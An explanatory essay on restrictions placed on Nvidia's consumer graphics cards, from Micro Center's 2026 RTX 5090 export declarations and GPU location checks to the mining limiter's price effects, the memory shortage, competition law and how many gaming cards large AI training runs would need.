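At the end of September 2026, Micro Center began asking RTX 5090 buyers for photo identification and a signed promise that the card would stay in the United States. The story came from a customer in Tustin, California, who bought a complete PC with the card and posted the form on Reddit. TechRadar's *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form* gives the form's title as "advanced computing product purchaser declaration".

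The buyer had to give a legal name, address, phone number and email address, according to the Chinese report *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (凤凰网, 2026). Anyone buying for somebody else also had to name the user and say where the computer would be and what it was for. *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* (Morales, 2026) also mentions the requirement to disclose the location.

TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) found that Micro Center's form follows federal guidance against diversion but does not appear to be a federal requirement. The export rules don't restrict sales by American shops to American gamers, but they forbid a shop to sell a card if it knows that the buyer intends to export it illegally. A signed declaration helps the shop show that it didn't know of any such plan.

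The promise is also stricter than the law, because a buyer has to keep the card out of every other country, including close US allies to which anyone may send an RTX 5090 without a licence. The Chinese headline says that buyers may not resell the card at all, but TechSpot's description of the form suggests that it forbids only resale abroad. TechSpot also asks what happens if a buyer sells the card years later and the next owner, who never signed the form, exports it.

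Reports disagree about whether the cards can be traced by serial number. 凤凰网 says that the form doesn't record serial numbers, and so questions whether it can do more than deter people. *Exporttilalom* (2026), on the small Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu, reports that the store manager told the customer that the hardware was traceable by serial number. Both may be true if Micro Center stores the number with the receipt. If it doesn't, an investigator who found an RTX 5090 in Shenzhen couldn't connect it to a particular declaration.

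Even a good record would mostly deter small buyers. A smuggler could pay twenty people to buy one card each, or use a supplier that doesn't ask for identification. TechRadar reports that some customers liked the form because they thought it would discourage scalpers, who buy scarce cards to resell at a profit. Two people on Reddit claimed that Micro Center wouldn't sell a second RTX 5090 to anyone who had already bought one. Such a limit would do more to spread the cards among gamers than a promise about exports.

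The form may not have affected many sales. By 16 October, Micro Center's website listed the RTX 5090 as "Not Carried" and the card was gone from Nvidia's online store (Schroth, 2026, *The RTX 5090 Has Vanished from NVIDIA’s Marketplace*). Export controls may not have caused either change, since Nvidia had reportedly stopped making the card.

### Checking where a GPU is

Nvidia can check what its data-centre customers tell it. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its data-centre GPUs must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been largely voluntary until then. Operators use the software to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The announcement came less than two weeks after the remote-access rule took effect,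 so Nvidia presumably wants to help its customers comply and to reassure the government.

A computer's internet address is easy to disguise, but a location check can also use the time a reply takes. A signal travels about 200km per millisecond through optical fibre. If a trusted server sends a question and gets the answer $t$ milliseconds later, the GPU can be at most

$$100 \times t$$

kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. An answer after 10 milliseconds puts the GPU within 1,000km. The owner can delay the answer, but that only makes the GPU look further away. The GPU also has to sign the answer with a secret key inside the chip, so that another computer closer to the server can't answer for it.

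Checking a card's location by how quickly it responds could work for gaming cards in principle. Shanghai is over 10,000km from Los Angeles, so a response from there would take more than 100 milliseconds. Even on a slow home connection, a card in California that responded within 50 milliseconds would prove that it wasn't in China. But people use gaming computers offline or leave them switched off for months, and a shop can't require private buyers to report to Nvidia as a condition of doing business. If a card stopped responding, the authorities would have to assume that its owner had disconnected it or switched it off.

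The Chip Security Act would require location checks on controlled chips. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department six months to impose this requirement on exported chips, and it required exporters to report any found in the wrong place. It identified the chips by their export classification, which would probably include the RTX 5090. The requirement would not directly address cards that American shops sell to smugglers, unless Nvidia built location checks into every card.

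Such plans have made Chinese officials suspicious. GamersNexus reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, described some American graphics products as a security risk and demanded answers about possible backdoors. In September 2025 the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a professional card Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

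There is less evidence that China restricts gaming cards. *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that restricted "RTX" products and accelerator systems were selling at twice their original price on the Chinese black market in June 2026. Nvidia also uses the RTX name for professional cards, so the report doesn't establish that the government had tried to stop companies from buying GeForce cards. MSI was still officially shipping the RTX 5090 D and D V2 to China when it denied responsibility for the pallets of standard cards there.

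## Effects on prices and supply

Nvidia introduced its mining limiter during a worldwide chip shortage, and the US first restricted a gaming card during an AI boom. Prices would have changed a lot in both periods even without the restrictions. Data from the mining boom of 2020 to 2022 are better than data from the current shortage for separating the effects of a restriction from those of demand.

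### Street prices during the mining boom

The RTX 3080 had a list price of $699, but some buyers paid up to $2,400, according to The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage*. Ordinary shops almost never had these cards in stock, so Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, used prices from StockX, a resale site that sells only unused cards. The averages below are for Nvidia's own versions of four cards between 3 June and 1 September 2021.

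| Card | List price | Average resale price | Resale as share of list | Hash rate | Resale price per MH/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | $399 | $1,027 | 257% | 60 MH/s | $17.05 |
| RTX 3070 | $499 | $1,103 | 221% | 62 MH/s | $17.85 |
| RTX 3080 | $699 | $1,661 | 238% | 98 MH/s | $16.97 |
| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | $2,308 | 154% | 121 MH/s | $19.05 |

Resale prices followed mining speed more closely than they followed Nvidia's list prices. The RTX 3070 had a list price 25% higher than the RTX 3060 Ti's, but it mined only 3% faster and resold for only 7% more. This suggests that miners strongly influenced prices, but it doesn't prove it, because the two cards also differ less in gaming speed than in list price.

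Miners could afford to pay this much. Wilson gives the RTX 3080's estimated mining income as $11.75 a day, so a miner who paid $1,661 would have earned it back in 141 days, before electricity costs. Gamers had to outbid miners who expected to recover the card's price by the end of the year.

### How many cards miners bought

An estimated 25% of graphics cards went to miners and speculators in the first quarter of 2021, according to Windows Central's *Ether prices continue to fall as affordable graphics card prospects improve*. Some speculators would have resold their cards to gamers, so the miners' share was probably lower.

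Another estimate starts from money. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* combines the sum in its title with sales data from Jon Peddie Research, which counted 49 million desktop GPUs sold for $51.8 billion in 2021. That is an average of $1,056 each, so $15 billion would buy

$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}056} \approx 14.2 \text{ million}$$

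cards, or 29% of that year's sales. But the boom lasted longer than 2021, so the share in any one year was probably smaller.

Ethereum's total hash rate gives a rough check on how many graphics cards miners added. It grew from about 300 million MH/s at the start of 2021 to over a billion in spring 2022. Miners would have needed about 12 million cards as fast as an RTX 3060 Ti to produce all of that growth. Specialised mining chips produced some of the growth, which lowers the estimate, but slower cards would raise it. Around ten million cards seems plausible, though the true figure could easily be several million higher or lower.

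In May 2022 the SEC (2022) announced that Nvidia would pay $5.5 million to settle charges about its reports for two consecutive quarters in 2017. The SEC found that Nvidia had reported strong growth in gaming revenue without disclosing that cryptocurrency mining was a significant cause. Nvidia had discussed how cryptocurrency affected other parts of its business, which gave the impression that its gaming business didn't depend much on mining. The company neither admitted nor denied the findings.

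According to the order in NYU Law's enforcement database, Nvidia "had information indicating that cryptomining was a significant factor" in the growth. Outsiders who relied on its accounts would have counted many miners as gamers. The order doesn't establish that Nvidia knew exactly how many cards miners had bought, and it doesn't cover 2021. By then Nvidia was reporting sales of its mining-only cards separately, but they came to only $550 million. If the $15 billion estimate is roughly right, miners spent nearly all of their money on other cards.

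### How closely card prices followed ether

Miners earned ether, Ethereum's currency. Wilson starts from the most that a miner would pay for a card:

$$C = a \times H \times E \times T$$

Here $H$ is the card's hash rate, $a$ is the ether that each unit of hash rate earns per day, $E$ is the price of ether and $T$ is the number of days the miner expects to use the card. A model's price should rise and fall with the price of ether if miners are the last bidders for it, but not if gamers outbid them. Wilson therefore expected a link only for the cards with the lowest price per MH/s, the RTX 3080 and the RTX 3060 Ti.

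Wilson compared 90 daily changes in each card's price with the change in ether's price on the same day. When ether rose by 1%, the price of the RTX 3080 rose by an average of 0.22% and that of the RTX 3060 Ti by 0.19%. The estimates for the RTX 3070 and RTX 3090 were smaller and not statistically significant, as Wilson had predicted.

The evidence for a contrast between the cards is limited. The RTX 3070's estimate of 0.05 is uncertain enough that its difference from the RTX 3060 Ti's 0.19 could easily be due to chance. Ether's price also explained only about 8% of the daily variation in the RTX 3080's price. Under Wilson's formula, a 1% rise in ether's price should raise the price of a miner's card by 1%, but the estimated rise was 0.22%. Sellers may have taken more than a day to react, or miners may not have expected a rise in ether to last.

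Torres-González (2025), in *Analyzing the correlation between the cryptocurrency market and the computational market*, tested for a long-run relationship between cryptocurrency and graphics card prices. The study used daily Amazon prices for AMD's Radeon RX 6700 XT in the United States, Germany and Japan from April 2021 to April 2022. It tested whether the prices were cointegrated, meaning that each may wander but they tend to return to a stable relationship. In the long run, a 1% rise in the price of ether was associated with a rise in the card's price of 0.31% in the United States, 0.33% in Germany and 0.60% in Japan.

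Ether ranged from $1,786 to $4,810 in that year. Under the American estimate, a rise from the bottom of that range to the top would increase the card's price by about 36%. The card's average American price was $998, more than twice its launch price of $479, so changes in ether's price alone can't explain the gap, although card prices might have been far lower with no mining at all. The American result is also the least secure, because its test statistic of −3.2 passes the threshold of −2.87 that Torres-González used but not the threshold of about −3.4 that cointegration tests of this kind normally require.

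Neither study proves that ether's price drove card prices, since something else, such as people having more money to spend during the pandemic, could have raised both. But miners had an obvious reason to pay more for cards when ether rose, and the price of one Radeon card is unlikely to have affected ether's.

### Whether the limiter lowered prices

Wilson's prices give a rough upper limit on how much Nvidia's limiter could have lowered card prices. If miners paid about $17 per MH/s and nobody else wanted the cards, halving the hash rate would have halved the price. The RTX 3060 Ti would have fallen from $1,027 to about $510 and the RTX 3080 from $1,661 to about $830, both still above list price. After miners recovered 70% of full speed in August 2021, the same calculation gives about $720 and $1,160. The real effect would have been smaller wherever gamers were willing to pay more than these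 estimated prices.

Wilson's study can't measure the limiter's effect, because it assigns every card its full hash rate and doesn't record which ones had the limiter. It also leaves out the RTX 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti, partly because they had just gone on sale. Nvidia sold both only with the limiter. When Wilson extended the data to early December 2021, the link with ether had weakened to 0.15 for the RTX 3080 and disappeared for the RTX 3060 Ti. Wilson attributes this to the approaching end of Ethereum mining. A growing share of cards with the limiter on the resale market could have had the same effect.

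The price gap between the limited and unlimited versions of the same model on the same day does not show how much the limiter helped gamers. Both versions were in circulation from May 2021 and were identical for games, so any gap presumably came from mining. But if the limited RTX 3070 sold for $200 less, the limiter might have lowered its price by $200, or it might have lowered it by $100 and sent miners to the unlimited version, raising that version's price by $100. Gamers as a group would have gained much less in the second case.

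Ether crashed in May 2021, which makes it hard to judge Nvidia's limiter by comparing card prices before and after that month. Card prices in Germany then fell towards list price for both Nvidia and AMD, Windows Central reported. In Torres-González's German data, the Radeon card got cheaper until about August and then rose to a peak in November or December, much as ether did. AMD had no limiter, so a fall in GeForce prices that summer isn't evidence that Nvidia's limiter worked.

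Miners defeated the limiter on most cards in May 2022, which should have made those cards more valuable. But Fortune (2022) reported that graphics card prices fell by an average of 15% that month, because cryptocurrency was crashing again. The price of ether moved sharply both times the limiter's effect should have been easiest to see, so nobody can reliably calculate that effect from the published data. The limiter probably lowered the price of limited cards somewhat, since it made them less useful to the miners bidding for them. Whether it lowered the average price gamers paid is unknown.

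### The end of Ethereum mining

Prices fell well before Ethereum ended mining in September 2022. Fortune cites an index that dropped by 40% between December 2021 and April 2022. If that drop is comparable with the 15% fall in May, cards lost about half their value in five months. Ether had become cheaper, and miners knew that mining would end. In Wilson's formula, the number of days of mining left, $T$, matters as much as the price of ether. At its 2021 income of $11.75 a day, an RTX 3080 with 60 days left could earn only $705.

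The blog post *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) charts eBay sale prices for used cards before the Merge, Ethereum's switch away from mining. It describes the effect on prices as devastating and argues that mining other coins with graphics cards was no longer profitable. A gap in its data leaves the exact timing of the fall unclear.

The end of mining helped gamers far more than the limiter has been shown to. It removed all of the miners' demand for both AMD and Nvidia cards, and it led miners to sell the cards they had. Limited cards ran games as well as unlimited ones, so gamers buying second-hand didn't need to check whether a card was limited.

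### The RTX 5090 since 2025

For a time after the RTX 5090's launch, buyers could get one at list price. The later prices below come from PCGamesN's *Nvidia is so dominated by AI*, TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*, Ferreira's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages* (2026), TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP*, and Tom's Hardware's report on Newegg, a large American online shop.

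| Date | Price | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $1,999 | List price |
| May 2026 | Over $4,000 | Current selling price |
| 1 September 2026 | $5,090 | Standard model in the US |
| 14 September 2026 | Up to $9,500 | Third-party sellers |
| 17 October 2026 | $8,500 | Amazon |
| 8 November 2026 | $7,680 | One Asus card on Amazon |
| 15 November 2026 | $6,599 | Cheapest of 21 models at Newegg |

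These prices aren't a consistent series, because a third-party seller may never find a buyer at the asking price. But even the cheapest card in November cost 3.3 times the launch price.

When HKEPC reported the bulk buying by Chinese companies in September 2026, the card had already cost twice its launch price for about four months. Either companies had been buying for much longer than reported, or something else raised the price first.

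### The memory shortage

Competition for memory chips may be limiting the supply of graphics cards. The firms that make memory for these cards also supply AI servers, and they can shift factory capacity to whichever is more profitable. In February 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, warned that supply constraints would hold back gaming in the next quarter "and beyond", according to MarketBeat. In May, Nvidia blamed high memory prices for weaker gaming sales, according to spilled.gg's *Nvidia quietly drops gaming as a standalone segment in its investor reports*. S&P Global (2026) noted in September that Nvidia's managers also expected memory costs to reduce profit margins.

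Cheap cards became more expensive too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) tracks the lowest in-stock price of each card in ten countries and reports that graphics card prices rose by 35% in three months. Even the RTX 5050, Nvidia's entry-level card, was 41% above its list price on average. AI companies have little reason to buy a card with only 8GB of memory, so their bulk buying can't directly explain its high price.

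The RTX 5050 also gives a rough idea of how much memory could have added to the price of the RTX 5090. The RTX 5050's US price had risen from a list price of about $250 to $420. If memory caused the whole increase, it added about $21 per gigabyte. At that rate, the RTX 5090's 32GB would add about $680, for a price of just under $2,700. The RTX 5090 uses a newer type of memory, but even if that memory had risen three times as much per gigabyte, the card would cost about $4,000, whereas it sold for at least $6,599.

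The rest of the increase probably reflects how few RTX 5090s reached the shops and how much AI buyers would pay for them. The price of the RTX 5080, the second-best gaming card, also rose, though less sharply. *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026) reported that the card, which has a list price of $999, had reached $2,000 at the end of October. At $21 per gigabyte, its 16GB of memory would account for only about a third of the rise. Some gamers had presumably given up on the RTX 5090 and were competing for the RTX 5080 instead.

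### What Nvidia's accounts reveal

Nvidia stopped reporting gaming revenue separately just as the shortage worsened, and now includes it in a category called Edge Computing. The company said the new categories would better reflect its "current and future growth drivers", according to PCGamesN.

| Quarter ending | Gaming | Edge Computing | All revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $4.3 billion | About $5.8 billion | $57.0 billion |
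| January 2026 | $3.7 billion | Not reported at the time | $68 billion |
| April 2026 | No longer reported | $6.4 billion | $81.6 billion |
| July 2026 | No longer reported | $7.2 billion | $96.2 billion |
| October 2026 | No longer reported | $8.2 billion | $115.8 billion |

The gaming figures come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion* and MarketBeat. The later ones come from PCGamesN, Nvidia and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The Edge Computing figure for October 2025 is derived from the 42% growth Nvidia reported a year later.

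Edge Computing revenue has grown in every quarter since the change, but Nvidia may not have sold more gaming cards. Prices rose over the same months, and spilled.gg attributes the category's early strength to workstations. Wccftech pointed out that there was no longer any way to tell how gaming was doing. Investors could see gaming revenue in 2017, though not how much of it came from miners, but in 2026 they can't see gaming revenue at all.

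Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer. Most of these commitments are presumably for data-centre products, since Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter was 13 times its Edge Computing revenue.

### The report that production had ended

On 10 October 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a leaked factory notice that Nvidia would stop making the RTX 5090 and its slower versions for China. According to the notice, a new RTX 5080 with 24GB of memory would become the top gaming card. A second leaker backed the report.

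About a week later, Jeff Fisher, who runs Nvidia's GeForce business, responded for the company in Taipei. He said that supply was "somewhat constrained" but that the card "has certainly not been discontinued" (Lilly, 2026, *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?*). The quotes are English translations from a Taiwanese report. Ferreira was openly sceptical and noted that Nvidia hadn't answered requests for official comment from Tom's Hardware and other sites.

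Later evidence is mixed. On 8 November TechRadar found no RTX 5090 desktop computers readily available from Lenovo or HP. A week later Newegg had 21 models of the card in stock and was selling 11 of them itself. That would be surprising if Nvidia had permanently cut off supply, although shops could still have been selling cards that Nvidia's partners had built earlier. Most likely, Nvidia reduced production or delivered fewer chips for a while, and the leaker or the factory mistook this for a permanent end to supply.

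### Why the two shortages differ

In 2021 Nvidia had few better uses for most of its gaming chips than GeForce cards. Miners and gamers competed for the finished cards, so a limiter that discouraged miners could leave more for gamers. In 2026 the chips and memory needed for gaming cards may go into other products instead. Nvidia can put a GB202 chip in a professional card that still sells for about twice as much as an RTX 5090, and memory makers can sell to data centres.

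Even a limiter that perfectly blocked AI use would only help gamers get the RTX 5090s that exist, as in the earlier example with only 20 chips. It would also lower the card's price, which would give Nvidia less reason to make more.

Nvidia's incentive to favour one card over the other depends on which part is scarcest. At $6,599, an RTX 5090 sells for $206 per gigabyte of memory, compared with $125 to $156 for the professional card. If Nvidia has plenty of chips but too little memory, the gaming card could be the more profitable use of it. That would be true only if Nvidia receives enough of the shop price, and much of the markup may go to card builders, shops and resellers instead.

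The existing restrictions may still keep the RTX 5090's price down. AI companies would pay more for the card if it had full tensor speed, direct transfer between cards and 96GB of memory, and its price would then probably be closer to the professional card's. The lack of these features gives gamers some protection, although the card still sold for far more than $1,999. The driver licence doesn't seem to have prevented bulk buying, and it doesn't apply to a workstation in an ordinary office.

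### Other buyers and other makers

People who bought second-hand cards gained most when the mining boom ended. Fortune mentions gamers, illustrators and other artists who could finally afford to upgrade. A collapse in AI demand might also bring used RTX 5090s onto the market, and gamers could use them unless they had been rebuilt with noisy server coolers. Meanwhile, a shortage of new cards also raises the price of old ones.

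Researchers on fixed budgets can buy much less computing power than before. A lab with $20,000 could have bought ten RTX 5090s at the launch price, with 320GB of memory in total. In November 2026 it could buy three, with 96GB in total, or one professional card with the same amount of memory. The shortage caused most of this reduction, but Nvidia's restrictions leave the lab with fewer alternatives.

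Small cloud firms that bought cards early are better off than those starting now. Suppose a host rents out an RTX 5090 for $506 a month, Cloudzy's lowest advertised price for a GPU server in April. It would recover the cost of a $1,999 card in four months and a $6,599 card in 13, excluding electricity and the rest of the server. The price rise has also made Nvidia's licence less of a burden, because a host that needs a lot of memory now pays less per gigabyte for a professional card, which it may legally put in a data centre, than for a consumer card.

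There is little evidence on whether Nvidia's restrictions helped AMD. AMD's RX 6700 XT sold for twice its launch price in 2021, but the chip shortage limited how many cards AMD could make. Shops were already selling every card they had, so AMD's refusal to restrict mining could hardly have increased its sales. Intel missed the mining boom almost entirely because most of its Arc gaming cards reached shops after Ethereum mining had ended.

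In 2026 both companies' cards are rising in price along with Nvidia's. TechSpot found that Radeon prices were rising faster than GeForce prices, though Radeon cards remained much better value. Some buyers may be switching from GeForce to Radeon. But memory also makes up a larger share of the cost of a cheaper card, so Radeon prices could rise faster even if AMD's sales had not increased.

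## Whether consumer cards should be restricted, and who should decide

Nobody has shown that Nvidia's mining limiter lowered the average price gamers paid, and in 2026 even a perfect AI limiter would only change who gets the few RTX 5090s that reach the shops. This weakens the case for restricting gaming cards but doesn't settle it, because some people think gamers should get the cards even if prices don't fall, and others worry more about what somebody could do with a warehouse full of GPUs. Both groups have to answer the objection that people who buy a card own it and should decide how to use it.

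### Gamers against other buyers

Nvidia defended its limiter in 2021 by saying that GeForce cards are for gaming. That argument is weak, since a GPU runs whatever program its owner gives it. Gamers can better argue that a company's higher bid reflects how much money it has to spend on cards, not how much good the card will do. A company can pay $6,599 for an RTX 5090 because the card will earn the money back, while a gamer has to pay out of wages.

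AMD refused to block any workload. A manufacturer that slows mining or AI on its cards favours some lawful uses over others, and it isn't obvious why gaming should take priority over a university's research or a small firm's chatbot, whose users also benefit from the card.

This reply is more convincing for AI than for mining. Ethereum automatically made guessing harder as more miners joined, which kept the rate of new coins nearly constant. An extra card therefore mostly earned coins that would otherwise have gone to other miners. It also made the network a little harder to attack, but that was a small benefit compared with the years of use a gamer would have got from the card. An extra card in an AI server does work that nobody would otherwise have done. So someone can consistently support a limiter on mining and oppose one on AI.

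### Sharing out scarce cards without changing them

A seller that wants gamers to get cards can choose its customers instead of altering the product. In 2021 Valve, which runs the PC games shop Steam, at first took reservations for its Steam Deck handheld console only from people who had already bought something on Steam. In early 2025 Nvidia invited Americans to apply to buy an RTX 5090 at list price if they had opened an Nvidia account by the card's launch day. Neither scheme limited what buyers could do with the hardware.

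Checking a customer's history matters because resellers can easily flood a simple lottery with entries under false names. Suppose a shop has 10,000 cards, 40,000 gamers enter once each, and 1,000 resellers enter 40 times each. The resellers hold half the entries and can expect 5,000 cards. If the shop accepts only old accounts and each reseller has four of those, their expected share falls to about 900 cards. A queue has the same weakness, and it also favours people with free time or a program that refreshes the page.

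A limit of one card per customer works well only when the list price is close to the market price. If a shop sells RTX 5090s at $1,999 and the market price is $6,599, a company that needs eight could pay eight people $500 each to buy them. It would spend about $20,000 in total instead of nearly $53,000. Someone who wins a card in a lottery could also resell it the next day for a profit of $4,600, and a gamer who values the card at $3,000 probably should. Gamers may like the money, but the cards still end up in servers.

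Nvidia could remove the incentive to resell cards by raising the list price. The resellers' profit would then go to Nvidia and its partners, who might use it to secure more memory chips, but Nvidia would give up on keeping the card affordable for ordinary gamers. Economists would mostly still prefer the higher price, as Tokarski's result on tolls and damages suggests. Gamers who couldn't afford the card would reasonably see Nvidia as acting like a scalper.

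More supply is the only remedy that gives cards to gamers without taking them from anybody else. It is also the slowest, because chip and memory factories cannot expand in a few months. In the meantime, gamers can share hardware through services such as Nvidia's GeForce Now, which rents them time on its GPUs and streams the picture to their screens. A card that one person uses for three hours a day could in theory serve eight people, but most gamers want to play in the evening, and streaming adds a delay that spoils some games.

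When the price gap is modest, choosing which customers can buy a card seems better than adding a limiter to it, because this can favour gamers without making the card worse for anyone. At late-2026 prices, neither approach would have much effect for long.

### What owners are entitled to

Many owners think a manufacturer should have no say over a product once it is sold. They can sell the card, take it apart or use it to heat a room, so they think they should be able to put it in a server. The best reply is that nobody has to buy a restricted card. If Nvidia sells a card for $329 and is honest that it mines more slowly, customers get what they paid for, just as the buyer of a cheap train ticket can't complain that it isn't valid at rush hour.

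That reply depends on the customer knowing about the restriction before buying. Nvidia did fairly well here by announcing the limiter openly, although it never explained what might trigger it. The reply also depends on the customer having a real choice, and one whose software needs CUDA can't easily switch to AMD.

Restrictions imposed after the sale are much harder to defend. Sony sold early versions of its PlayStation 3 console with a feature that let owners install Linux, and the US Air Force linked about 1,760 of the consoles into a cheap supercomputer. In 2010 Sony removed the feature in an update, citing security. Owners who refused the update lost access to online games. Sony later agreed to pay $3.75 million to settle a class action. The case is similar to that of gaming cards in data centres, since both involve cheap consumer hardware that turned out to be good at serious computing.

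Apple had a better excuse when it slowed older iPhones through an update, because worn batteries were making the phones shut down without warning. French authorities still fined it €25 million in 2020 for not telling customers that the update could slow their phones. This suggests a reasonable rule for graphics cards: a maker may need to change a product it has sold in order to fix a fault, but it should tell customers, and it should offer a refund if it takes away something they paid for.

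Nvidia's data-centre clause fails that test because it applied to cards that people already owned. The lack of direct transfer on the RTX 4090 is a borderline case, since Nvidia hadn't advertised the feature but its driver listed it as available. A card that needs a renewable licence would raise a new problem, because its usefulness would depend on somebody's future decisions. Even if Nvidia printed the requirement clearly on the box, buyers wouldn't know what they were buying.

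### When segmentation breaks competition law

Nvidia shipped 94% of graphics cards for desktop computers in the second quarter of 2025, according to Jon Peddie Research. A share that large makes competition law relevant, but in the United States it doesn't make it unlawful to charge different groups different prices. Section 2 of the Sherman Act applies when a firm gains or keeps monopoly power by shutting out rivals. High prices alone don't violate it, and in Verizon v. Trinko (2004) the Supreme Court called monopoly prices "an important element of the free-market system".

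The data-centre clause mostly pushes customers from one Nvidia product to a more expensive one. If anything, it gives them a reason to try AMD. A lawsuit would be much more likely to succeed if Nvidia used the clause against rivals, for example by letting a cloud company rent out GeForce cards only if it bought no AMD accelerators. Threatening to deliver accelerators late to customers who also bought from AMD would raise similar problems, regardless of the licence terms.

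An older American law, the Robinson-Patman Act, addresses price discrimination directly. It covers goods "of like grade and quality" and mainly protects businesses whose competitors get a better price. An RTX PRO 6000 has three times as much memory as an RTX 5090, so a court would probably treat the two cards as different goods. Gamers and data centres also don't compete with each other.

EU law is stricter with dominant firms, and the Court of Justice normally treats a market share above 50% as evidence of dominance. Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids dominant firms from limiting markets in ways that harm consumers, or from disadvantaging some trading partners by giving them different terms for equivalent deals. In United Brands (1978), the court held that the seller of Chiquita bananas had abused its position by forbidding distributors to resell them while they were still green. Only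 green bananas survive a long journey, so the ban helped to keep national markets separate.

A cloud host could argue that Nvidia's clause works in a similar way, because it stops small hosts from using cheap cards to undercut large ones. The complaint would be even stronger if Nvidia had quietly let one of the host's competitors use GeForce cards. But the court held in MEO (2018) that unequal treatment isn't enough unless it can distort competition between the trading partners. Nvidia could also try to justify the clause on technical grounds, though its old exception for miners would make that harder.

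Several authorities have looked at Nvidia, mostly for other reasons:

- French competition officials raided a company in the graphics card sector in September 2023, which press reports identified as Nvidia. In an opinion on generative AI the following year, France's competition authority expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA and listed unfair contract terms among the possible risks from chip suppliers.
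- Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2024 disclosed that regulators in the EU, the United Kingdom and China had asked about its GPU sales and how it allocated supply.
- The US Justice Department was reported in 2024 to be looking into complaints that Nvidia penalised customers who also bought from rivals.
- China's market regulator made a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken competition law. The case concerned conditions attached to its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company.

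None of them appears to have ruled on whether Nvidia may keep GeForce cards out of data centres or limit their mining speed. The questions about supply come closest to this issue, because an authority investigating who gets scarce GPUs may eventually ask why some customers can't use the cheaper consumer cards.

### How many gaming cards a large model takes

Some AI researchers want governments to control the chips that could train dangerous models. Whether such controls need to include gaming cards depends largely on how many cards that training would take. The RTX 5090 has a peak speed of 209.5 TFLOPS in ordinary 16-bit training. If it achieves 35% of that on average, which is realistic for a well-run cluster, the number of card-years in a training run of $10^{26}$ operations is

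$$\frac{10^{26}}{209.5 \times 10^{12} \times 0.35 \times 3.16 \times 10^{7}} \approx 43{,}000$$

where the last figure in the denominator is the number of seconds in a year. To finish in 100 days, somebody would need about 158,000 cards. At $6,599 each they would cost just over $1 billion, and they would draw 91 megawatts before cooling. The largest models of 2025 took several times as many operations.

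This estimate leaves out the time the cards spend waiting for each other. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) examines the extreme case, in which the computers are in different homes and upload at about 60 megabits per second. With the simplest method, a model with 671 billion weights would take 5,000 years to train. Newer methods let each computer work alone for up to 500 steps before it shares its results, which slightly reduces the model's quality. The loss grows with the number of computers. Epoch AI's rough extrapolation is that 10,000 computers would need six times as many operations as a single data centre to train an equally good model, which would raise 43,000 card-years to about 260,000.

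Smaller jobs are much more feasible. The table includes two limits from the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). It also includes INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on computers on several continents.

| Operations | What they correspond to | RTX 5090 card-years |
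|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | Training that needs approval under the proposed treaty | 4.3 |
| $6 \times 10^{22}$ | INTELLECT-1 | 26 |
| $10^{24}$ | Training that the proposed treaty bans | 430 |
| $10^{25}$ | Training that brings extra duties under the EU's AI Act | 4,300 |
| $10^{26}$ | The example above | 43,000 |

People who adapt an existing model skip nearly all of this work, because the model has already learned language and facts from trillions of tokens. Ansari reports that such fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computing. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model with 7 billion weights on 100 million tokens of new text would need $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, at six per weight for each token, or 16 hours on one RTX 5090. The hobbyist would have to freeze most of the weights to fit the job in the card's 32GB of memory, which also saves some arithmetic. Running the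 model requires no training and takes only two operations per weight for each token, so one card can write a 500-token answer in about four seconds.

A rule on gaming cards could hardly affect who trains the largest AI models, but it could affect who adapts and runs small ones. Those people are mostly students, hobbyists and small firms.

### The case for exempting gaming cards

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose sealing a small extra processor in with each AI chip. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. They wrote the report for ARIA, a British government research funding agency, and want countries to use the technology to check each other's compliance with AI agreements. They think consumer GPUs could probably be exempt, although they consider Nvidia's best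 gaming cards nearly as powerful for AI as its data-centre chips and arguably better value.

Governments and big companies probably wouldn't build large clusters of gaming cards in secret, because inspectors and intelligence agencies would soon notice them. A secret buyer would struggle to collect enough cards, and would become more conspicuous the more of the supply it bought. Distributors could also be required to document that a random sample of their cards had gone to ordinary consumers.

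That leaves criminals and terrorists with a few cards each. Aarne and Petrie accept that such people could run and fine-tune models, but argue that they wouldn't have powerful ones, because the same hardware would protect the weights of those models from theft. If a few cards did turn out to be dangerous, restricting new ones would come too late, since nobody could recall the millions already in people's homes. Police and intelligence agencies would have to deal with the threat anyway, so the restriction would burden trade and ordinary users for very little benefit.

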